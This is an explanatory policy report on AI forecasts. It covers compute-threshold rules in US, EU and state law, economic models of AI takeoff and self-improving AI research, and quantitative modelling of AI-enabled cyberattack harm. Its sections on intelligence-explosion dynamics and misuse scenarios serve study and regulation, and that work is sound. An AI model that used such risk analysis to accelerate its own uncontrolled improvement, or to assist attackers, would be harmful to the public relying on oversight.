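titotal was less bothered by the model's existence than by people basing life decisions on it. He recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Defenders of the forecast replied that most people were doing nothing about AI, which was also a bet on a forecast, usually one that nobody had written down. A person who saves less for a few years or changes career can recover if AI turns out to be slow, whereas a government that has prepared nothing may not recover if it is fast. They also doubted that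 robust plans always exist. Someone who expects automated research in two years should lobby today's officials, while someone who expects it in thirty might do better to spend a decade gaining expertise.

The defenders are right that inaction needs a justification too, but being wrong does much more harm in some decisions than in others. Kokotajlo recommended two policies in the Senate, and one depends on his dates far more than the other. The first was much greater transparency about what happens inside AI companies, including full investigations of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. This would be useful on every one of titotal's six curves, and it would also produce the evidence needed to choose between them. The second was to cut the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. This might provide badly needed time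 if automated research is a year away, but it would delay useful technology for little benefit if automated research is twenty years away, so a senator has to form some view of the forecast before voting for it.

Mowshowitz, who takes short timelines very seriously, largely agreed with titotal on this point. He rejected both plans that assume there is time beyond 2027 and plans that have no fallback if nothing dramatic happens that year.

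## Compute thresholds and compute forecasts in law

Kokotajlo asked senators to limit the share of computing power that two companies spend on AI research. Several governments had already adopted simpler rules based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a single model. They measured it in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. About six weeks later, European Union negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as high, for the EU AI Act.

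### One trend, two lines

Officials chose the EU and American compute thresholds by looking at the largest models of the day. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at either level. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the compute used to train AI models had grown four to five times a year for a decade. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU set its threshold below that, and four models from 2023 already exceeded it. The American threshold was twice Gemini Ultra's figure, so it applied only to models that did not exist yet.

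The European Commission said at the time that its threshold would capture the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Gemini, whose abilities nobody yet understood well enough. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers called compute an approximation of what a model can do and wrote that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improved. Biden's order contains no explanation of its 10^26 threshold, which was a placeholder until the Commerce Department could write a technical definition. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

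If the training compute of the largest models had kept growing 4.5-fold a year from Gemini Ultra's level, a model would have passed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations by mid-2024. But the largest model released that year was GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and as far as outsiders could tell, no released model had crossed the threshold by then.

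States continued to use the threshold of 10^26 operations after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. California's legislature had included it in SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also used 10^26, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the final text follows California's.

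Each adoption increased the threshold's institutional authority, but none added a new measurement. The adoptions may now start to count as evidence for each other. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* describes a yearly review that must check the law's definitions against, among other things, "widely accepted national and international standards".

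### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the best case for using compute as a first filter. Compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. They do not think compute measures danger. In their scheme, crossing the threshold triggers notification and closer study, and the results determine what the developer has to do.

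A rough calculation shows why the measure appeals to regulators. Suppose a chip carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $139 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | $1.4 billion |

Renting 29,000 chips for three months requires a large building, a lot of electricity and a budget approved well in advance. Few companies can afford this, so the compute threshold exempts almost everyone else. A developer can also calculate a model's training FLOP count while still ordering chips, before there is a model whose abilities can be tested.

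California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but much worse on the third, because the big AI companies keep their training compute secret from competitors.

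### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* every year, a capability that took *C* FLOP takes *C* / *g*^*t* after *t* years. With *g* = 3, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^24 after about two years, because 3^2.1 is about 10.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a tenth is enough | Compute needed in late 2026 to match a 10^25 model from late 2023 |
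|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 8 × 10^22 |

The range in the table is realistic. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year.

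Developers can also stay under a threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output so that it gains much of the larger model's ability with relatively little compute. The EU counts compute spent on generating synthetic training data, which closes part of this gap. Many models now also improve their answers by reasoning for longer when somebody uses them, and the training total excludes that compute. Kumar and Manning expected training's share of AI compute to fall from 40% in 2025 to 30% in 2027. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are based on an overestimate of how well anyone can predict which skills will appear at which scale.

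The most damaging evidence came from a company the rules were meant to cover. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), he said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and many recent gains had come from better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules.

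California's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025), so the state's counting method does not explain the low figures. Anthropic's figures also include this later training, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there sensibly cautions that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26.

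McCandlish did not conclude that governments should stop counting compute. Anthropic had supported 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. He also wanted rules to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Heim and Koessler similarly wanted regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. The disclosure is strong evidence against using 10^26 as the only test in 2026, but weaker evidence against using compute as a filter, because a lower threshold would have caught more of these models. However, a lower threshold also makes violations easier to hide, since by the calculation above a run at 10^25 needs only 2,900 chips.

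### How many models will cross

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models, because companies keep buying more chips. Kumar and Manning estimated how many models would exceed different thresholds. They projected that the compute available for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of estimates of 3.4 and 6.3 with weights they called subjective. They then assumed that the largest model each year would use 5% to 50% of the compute set aside for training released models. In their projection, about 90% of that compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, much as in earlier years. A program drew models at random until each size class had used up its compute, then counted the models above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times with different inputs.

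| Models covered | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

(Medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals.)

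Kumar and Manning checked their model against the real counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside the 90% interval. They called this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the check was mostly calibration. The count in April 2025 is a better test. About 30 public models were then above 10^25 and two were above 10^26. Interpolating linearly between the model's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives 29 and two. The match is good, but it covers less than four months.

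Nobody can check the forecast for the end of 2026 as thoroughly, because companies keep the compute of most leading models secret and outsiders have to estimate it. If outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute, as McCandlish said, any public count of models above 10^26 probably includes some Claude models that are below it. The forecast may still be right, since other developers may train less efficiently.

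The intervals leave out some sources of uncertainty. Kumar and Manning allocated 40% of AI compute to training at first and 30% later, while GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, allocates 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028. With GATE's shares, more than twice as much compute would go to training. The forecast also does not count exactly the models a law would regulate, because some models may be available only in China and companies that modify an existing model may also come under the EU's rules.

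The bottom row of the table describes a threshold that moves with the largest model. It would cover about 15 new models a year, giving regulators a far steadier workload. But a model would escape scrutiny whenever a rival trained a much bigger one, even though it was just as dangerous as before. Regulators would also have to know how much compute the largest model had used.

### The chip rule of January 2025

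The Biden administration used 10^26 again in its last days, in an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule restricted exports of closed models trained with more compute than that, to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. It also limited exports of advanced chips. Most countries could import roughly 50,000 by 2027, while approved companies had larger allowances that rose over time to match the growth officials expected in frontier training clusters.

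On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had campaigned against it. The rule ended for political reasons, and the department did not claim that the projections of compute were wrong. Kumar and Manning had published their forecast of how many models the rule would cover only 19 days before the announcement.

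The rule might have become less effective anyway. On the assumptions used above, 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, which is more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. A country that put its whole ration in one place could have trained a model of that size if its algorithms were as good as Anthropic's. The officials who wrote the rule could not have known this, but it suggests that the caps would have restrained other countries less than the officials intended.

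### Where the lines stand

| Rule | Line | Status in December 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 10^26 FLOP | Ended January 2025 | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | The Commission, up or down |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
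| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above a revenue limit | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The legislature; a state regulator can write detailed rules |
| Chip export rule | 10^26 FLOP for closed models | Commerce Department announced withdrawal in May 2025 | The Commerce Department |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The company must assess and reduce the model's risks, but it can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's lawmakers were more reluctant to delegate this kind of power. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation, but under SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on changing the law's scope.

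Both states now also rely on revenue. California's committee first added a revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. Revenue tests address part of the main objection to a lower compute threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would set the threshold at 10^25. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later said the costs could give richer laboratories an advantage over smaller ones.

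Kumar and Manning's forecast partly supports Sacks, because it has about three times as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26 at the end of 2026. But a revenue test like California's would exempt the small companies he worries about, whatever their compute. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) also reports that Sacks compared the proposed line with leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP. McCandlish's disclosure four days after those remarks showed that his figure was at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic has its own interests here, but McCandlish expected the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

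Federal officials have moved away from compute as a criterion. A June 2026 executive order directs agencies to develop a classified test of a model's hacking abilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (DLA Piper, 2026). Such a test measures one danger directly, but outsiders cannot examine it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Someone at METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred this to using compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit.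 Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, doesn't affect pretraining loss, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

In November 2026 the Governor of California proposed baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Department of Technology's first report on whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model is due by 1 January 2027, the day New York's version of that definition takes effect.

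## Economic models of an AI takeoff

Finance ministries and central banks have to guess how much AI will add to output, and economists' estimates differ more than a hundredfold. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, expects AI to raise GDP by 1% to 1.5% over ten years (Lichtenberg 2026, in *Fortune*). In the default run of Epoch AI's GATE model, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 alone.

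In his task-based model, Acemoglu estimates how many tasks AI can do more cheaply than people and multiplies that number by the average saving. GATE is a takeoff model, in which better AI generates money or research that is used to build still better AI.

### From computing power to GDP

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces economists' work on AI that speeds up its own development to a 2017 paper on automation and growth and a 2023 report by Tom Davidson. In Davidson's model, better algorithms and spending on chips let developers train more capable systems, which do a growing share of all tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. His best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The AI 2027 forecasters later used a simplified version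 of his model.

GATE, released in March 2025, connects the same feedback to a standard model of economic growth. One module turns investment into computing power, a second turns computing power into automated tasks, and a third turns automated tasks into output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner decides how much the world invests, aiming to give households as much consumption as possible over time. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), reported that growth in the model ran at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year while automation was under way. It advised readers to treat the results as a qualitative description.

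Growth in GATE can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, even though the model includes bottlenecks. A parameter, ρ, is set to −0.65, which means that even a large surplus of one kind of work cannot fully replace another. In a simplified version of the calculation, AI does 30% of tasks in unlimited amounts and people move to the other 70%. The combined output of all labour then rises to at most 0.7^(1/ρ − 1), or about 2.5 times its old level. If displaced workers cannot move, it rises to only 1.7 times that level.

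A 2.5-fold rise in output is less than 1% a year over a century but 25% a year over four years. The bottleneck therefore limits how far output can rise, and the planner's investment largely determines how fast. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), by two Epoch AI researchers, reported that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital of all kinds that year, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter). That is about 1.5% of the planner's figure.

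Potlogea and Ho called GATE's forecast for 2027 far too aggressive. They tried adding cautious investors, AI companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who cannot change jobs, but growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. They worried that adding more bottlenecks would force the model to give the answer they wanted. That is a good reason not to tune it, but they also took the gap between GATE's investment figures and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good evidence against the model, because investment is one of the few GATE outputs that anyone can already check, and the model's figures were far off.

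In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised the treatment of hardware and software but thought the fixed value of ρ was a serious limitation. AI that helps experienced workers today may supervise or replace them later, so ρ could change over time, and many of the predictions might not hold if it did. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, concedes that very little evidence exists for many of the key parameters.

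### When software improves itself

Some AI researchers think GATE is too conservative, because it leaves out the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips or a bigger economy. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of compute, and let R be the amount of research. Economists usually write the speed of improvement as

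dS/dt = S^(1−b) × R^a

In a simple model of software progress, the growth rate of software is R^a / S^b, where R is the amount of research and S is the level of software. The parameter a measures how much extra research helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The parameter b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If people do the research, R does not depend on S, and the growth rate falls unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

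If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. R then rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate varies as S^(a−b). Progress speeds up only if a is greater than b, that is, if a/b is above 1.

Suppose a is 0.6 and software has improved 1,024-fold. If b is 0.5, the growth rate has doubled (1,024^0.1 = 2). If b is 0.75, it has fallen to about a third of what it was (1,024^(−0.15) ≈ 0.35). In the second case, progress slows even though AI does all the research, so full automation is not enough for a takeoff.

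Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put averages of published estimates into this equation, 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b. In their model, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

The ratio a/b determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference a − b determines how quickly. In the table, the first doubling always takes 4.5 months, and only a and b vary.

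| a | b | a/b | Software improvement needed for tenfold faster progress | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 370 times | 17 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.4 | 760,000 times | 3 years |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 10 billion times | 5 years |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 | Never happens | Never |

The first two rows have the same ratio, but the second takes twice as long and needs an improvement that may be physically impossible. An a of 1.40 is also odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. In the growth theory the equation comes from, a is at most 1.

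Whenever a exceeds b, the equation also implies infinite progress in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. If the speed of improvement were S × log(S), for example, progress would outrun any exponential but never become infinite. The paper also stresses the time it takes to build one AI system and use it to build the next. If that takes at least a month, at most twelve generations can occur in a year. Even if each is ten times better than the last, the total gain is a trillionfold, which is enormous but finite.

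This objection also applies to the 17-month calculation, which ends with software efficiency doubling every two weeks. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. They suggest developers might keep improving the same model after its main training run, but say it is unclear how far that can go.

### What the estimates of a and b rest on

The averages come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Its central estimates of a/b for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill measured the amount of research by counting the different authors who had published papers in each area. This count leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields and gives brilliant and mediocre researchers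 equal weight.

The data also come from years when compute was growing very fast. Some of the progress attributed to ideas may have come from extra chips, which would make a/b too high. Leaving out other factors, such as improvements made after a model's main training, would make it too low. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, concluded that the evidence favoured acceleration. The three intervals support this only as a best guess.

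Research also needs compute for experiments. When Ho and Whitfill used data from an AI lab and gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research, the return to adding researchers alone fell about threefold, to below 1. How much the need for compute limits progress depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which is measured by the substitution parameter ρ. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with a ρ of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This matches the formula 0.5^(1/ρ), which gives both inputs equal weight. With GATE's ρ of −0.65, the formula gives a limit of about threefold.

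Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can substitute for compute, using data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024. They found that researchers could do so under one set of assumptions, but not under another that allowed for experiments that grow along with the largest models. With only four companies, the data could not settle which set was right.

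Cunningham and colleagues avoided estimating a and b separately. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research output by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain from AI after a rise of 16 points, or about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues thought even that was probably an overestimate. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points. In later polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speed-up, but for a more capable model, and METR put little weight on those polls.

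The same paper explains why an acceleration might stop early. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI reduces one of them to almost no compute. Total compute falls by nearly half, but improving that step further saves almost nothing. Progress would look like the start of a takeoff, then stall because the second step still needs as much compute as before.

Some models combine this software feedback with the money that a growing economy invests in research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated full automation of software research and 5% automation of research elsewhere, and growth became infinite within six years. Their condition for explosive growth is clear and useful, but the six-year estimate depends on the same kind of thinly supported parameters.

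### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses Hulten's theorem to calculate AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The effect equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects times the average cost saving on those tasks, so it can be calculated without a computer.

| Step | Input | Running product |
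|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with, as a share of wages | about 20% | 20% |
| Share of these that companies will find worth automating within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | about 53% | 0.66% |

An April 2024 draft by Acemoglu, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.71%. Acemoglu then lowered his estimate to about 0.55%, because the early experiments covered tasks with clear measures of success and harder tasks would probably bring smaller savings. GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity because companies would also invest more.

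The inputs deserve as much suspicion as Ho and Whitfill's. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the language models behind most current forecasts. It also depends on prices, and one study cited by Chan and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The 27% came from a few experiments with early tools, and it could be too high for some work, since METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

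Doubling each of the first three inputs would multiply the result by eight, to 5.3%, which is still only about half a percentage point a year. Even if AI could help with every task and automating all of them were profitable, the formula would give about 14% over the decade. No set of inputs near Acemoglu's can produce a takeoff, because nothing in his calculation feeds back into better AI. He thought AI was unlikely to transform scientific research within ten years, so he left that out. But Chan and colleagues report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. GATE has the opposite bias, because its builders assumed that AI would eventually be able to do any task, given enough compute and innovation.

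Others have reached much higher figures with the task-based method. Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjusting for failures and bottlenecks. *AI Economics* (2026) compares this calculation with Acemoglu's and finds that both cover nearly the same share of wages, 18% to 20%. Anthropic left out the 23% step, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. Removing that step from Acemoglu's table raises his result to 2.9% over ten years. Most of the remaining gap comes from Anthropic's larger estimates of the savings on each task, which it based on its own users' conversations.

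### What officials have used

Officials have found the task-based method much easier to adopt. In 2024, economists at the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, used Acemoglu's framework but assumed higher adoption rates. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly four to nine times his figure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that analyses policy for lawmakers, also used his two-part formula with its own inputs. Its *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

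These economists kept Acemoglu's structure but rejected his numbers, so the evidence for his numbers cannot explain why the method is popular. Familiarity and convenience explain it better. The formula uses wage and occupation data that statistical agencies already collect, and it produces a modest percentage over ten years, the form budget projections need. A cautious official could also reasonably prefer a model with few unmeasured parameters, but that choice rules out a takeoff before anyone looks at the evidence for it.

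An institution can also use only the first step, measuring exposure. The International Monetary Fund's best-known figure is that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs around the world, as MIT Sloan notes. That figure can't be used to estimate growth without also estimating the savings.

Central bankers have mostly preferred scenarios and historical analogies. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of American living standards in which one line rose sharply after a "singularity" and another fell to zero with human extinction. The bank's economists wrote that there was little evidence for giving either outcome much weight. In a 2025 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described two scenarios, one of incremental change and one of transformation. He returned to the subject in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr,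 2026).

The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), used a sketch of the productivity J-curve. On this theory, measured productivity first falls while companies spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, and rises later. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee about the decades it took factories to reorganise around the electric dynamo. Such analogies are familiar, and they are hard to refute because a lack of visible gains fits the theory as well as a boom does.

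Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump nominated in January 2026 to chair the Federal Reserve, used neither kind of model when he argued that an AI boom would make room for lower interest rates, which Trump wanted. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* reports that leading academics polled by the *Financial Times* dismissed the claim. The direction of the argument is plausible, since higher productivity can hold prices down, but the argument depends heavily on timing. The New York Fed's economists found that AI investment was already pushing prices up, while the productivity gains remained uncertain.

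Takeoff models have reached officials mainly through briefings and expert reports and, like AI 2027, have gained influence without formal endorsement. Slides for an early version of the Davidson and Halperin model, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), appear on the website of the Hong Kong Academy of Finance, which works with the city's financial regulators. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government published in 2026, lists Davidson and Acemoglu among its many contributors. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues say that takeoff models increasingly shape expectations and investment, although no one has independently validated them.

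### What had happened by late 2026

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated AI's effect on the American economy so far. He found that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect was small for such a large investment because most of the money went on imports. Both figures measure the effect of spending, which would exist even if AI never made anyone more productive, so they don't test Acemoglu's estimate. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

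That description fits Acemoglu's forecast but only weakly supports it. A gain of 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small to detect in national statistics, and the J-curve also predicts small gains at first. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity or jobs over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If they are right, productivity will rise about seven times as fast as Acemoglu's figure implies.

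Some economists think the gains have begun to show. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, said in February 2026 that American productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that "liftoff" had begun. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, had found no sign of AI in the aggregate figures, but changed its conclusion in March after a large upward revision to the data. If AI had caused the whole increase, the gain in that one year would have exceeded Acemoglu's estimate for the decade. Productivity growth often swings by that much for other reasons, so one good year is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

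GATE's economic forecast has fared much worse, because no large economy is growing at close to 23% a year. But slow GDP growth doesn't necessarily contradict the software models. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI could speed up its own development for some time while offices and factories changed little. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with Furman's estimate.

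A one-time doubling of speed can happen without self-sustaining feedback, so it does not show that a exceeds b. To tell the difference, economists need to know how AI companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

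## Numerical estimates of harm from AI misuse

Developers of the most advanced AI models can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. The code commits them to modelling large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with "state of the art" methods, which it does not define. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts have not agreed on what those methods are. California's SB 53 also leaves the method open. It defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but does not specify how likely such an event must be before a company has to act.

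Most companies' own safety limits are vaguer. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026), by some of the same researchers, found that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had set limits at "sufficient", "meaningful" or "material" uplift for attackers, without saying how much that is. Magic, a small AI company, set its limit at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws. OpenAI's 2023 draft treated a doubling of attackers' productivity as high risk, but OpenAI later dropped the figure. American aviation rules, by contrast, limit any failure that would bring down an aircraft to less than once in a billion flight hours.

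### From a scenario to a sum of money

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has made one of the most detailed attempts to estimate harm from AI numerically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) set out SaferAI's method in December 2025, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to cyberattacks.

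The work starts with a choice of scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a way of attacking, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks. The team discarded the unrealistic ones, the near-duplicates and those where AI would hardly help. It kept nine, ranging from amateurs who send phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to espionage by states. For each scenario it splits the yearly damage into four factors:

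yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The team then splits the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and collecting the files. Experts estimate the probability that each step will work if the previous one did, and the team multiplies these probabilities to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds, much as Rasmussen's team did with its event trees.

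The first set of estimates is for the case where attackers get no useful help from AI. Suppose that 10 groups each make 2 attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed and that each successful attempt does $50 million of damage. The expected damage is 10 × 2 × 0.05 × $50 million, or $50 million a year.

To add AI to the estimate, the team measures its ability with two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and asks experts questions such as: if this is the hardest task that an AI can solve reliably, how likely is a criminal group using that AI to complete this step? The team uses the answers to convert a benchmark score into a value for each factor. In the example, experts might decide that AI at a certain level would double the number of attempts and raise the success rate to 8%, which gives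 $160 million a year.

Experts also give the lowest and highest values they find plausible for each factor. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible damage. The last two rows of this invented table show how wide that spread can be.

| Case | Groups | Attempts each | Success | Damage per success | Expected yearly damage |
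|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 2 | 5% | $50 million | $50 million |
| With AI, best guesses | 10 | 4 | 8% | $50 million | $160 million |
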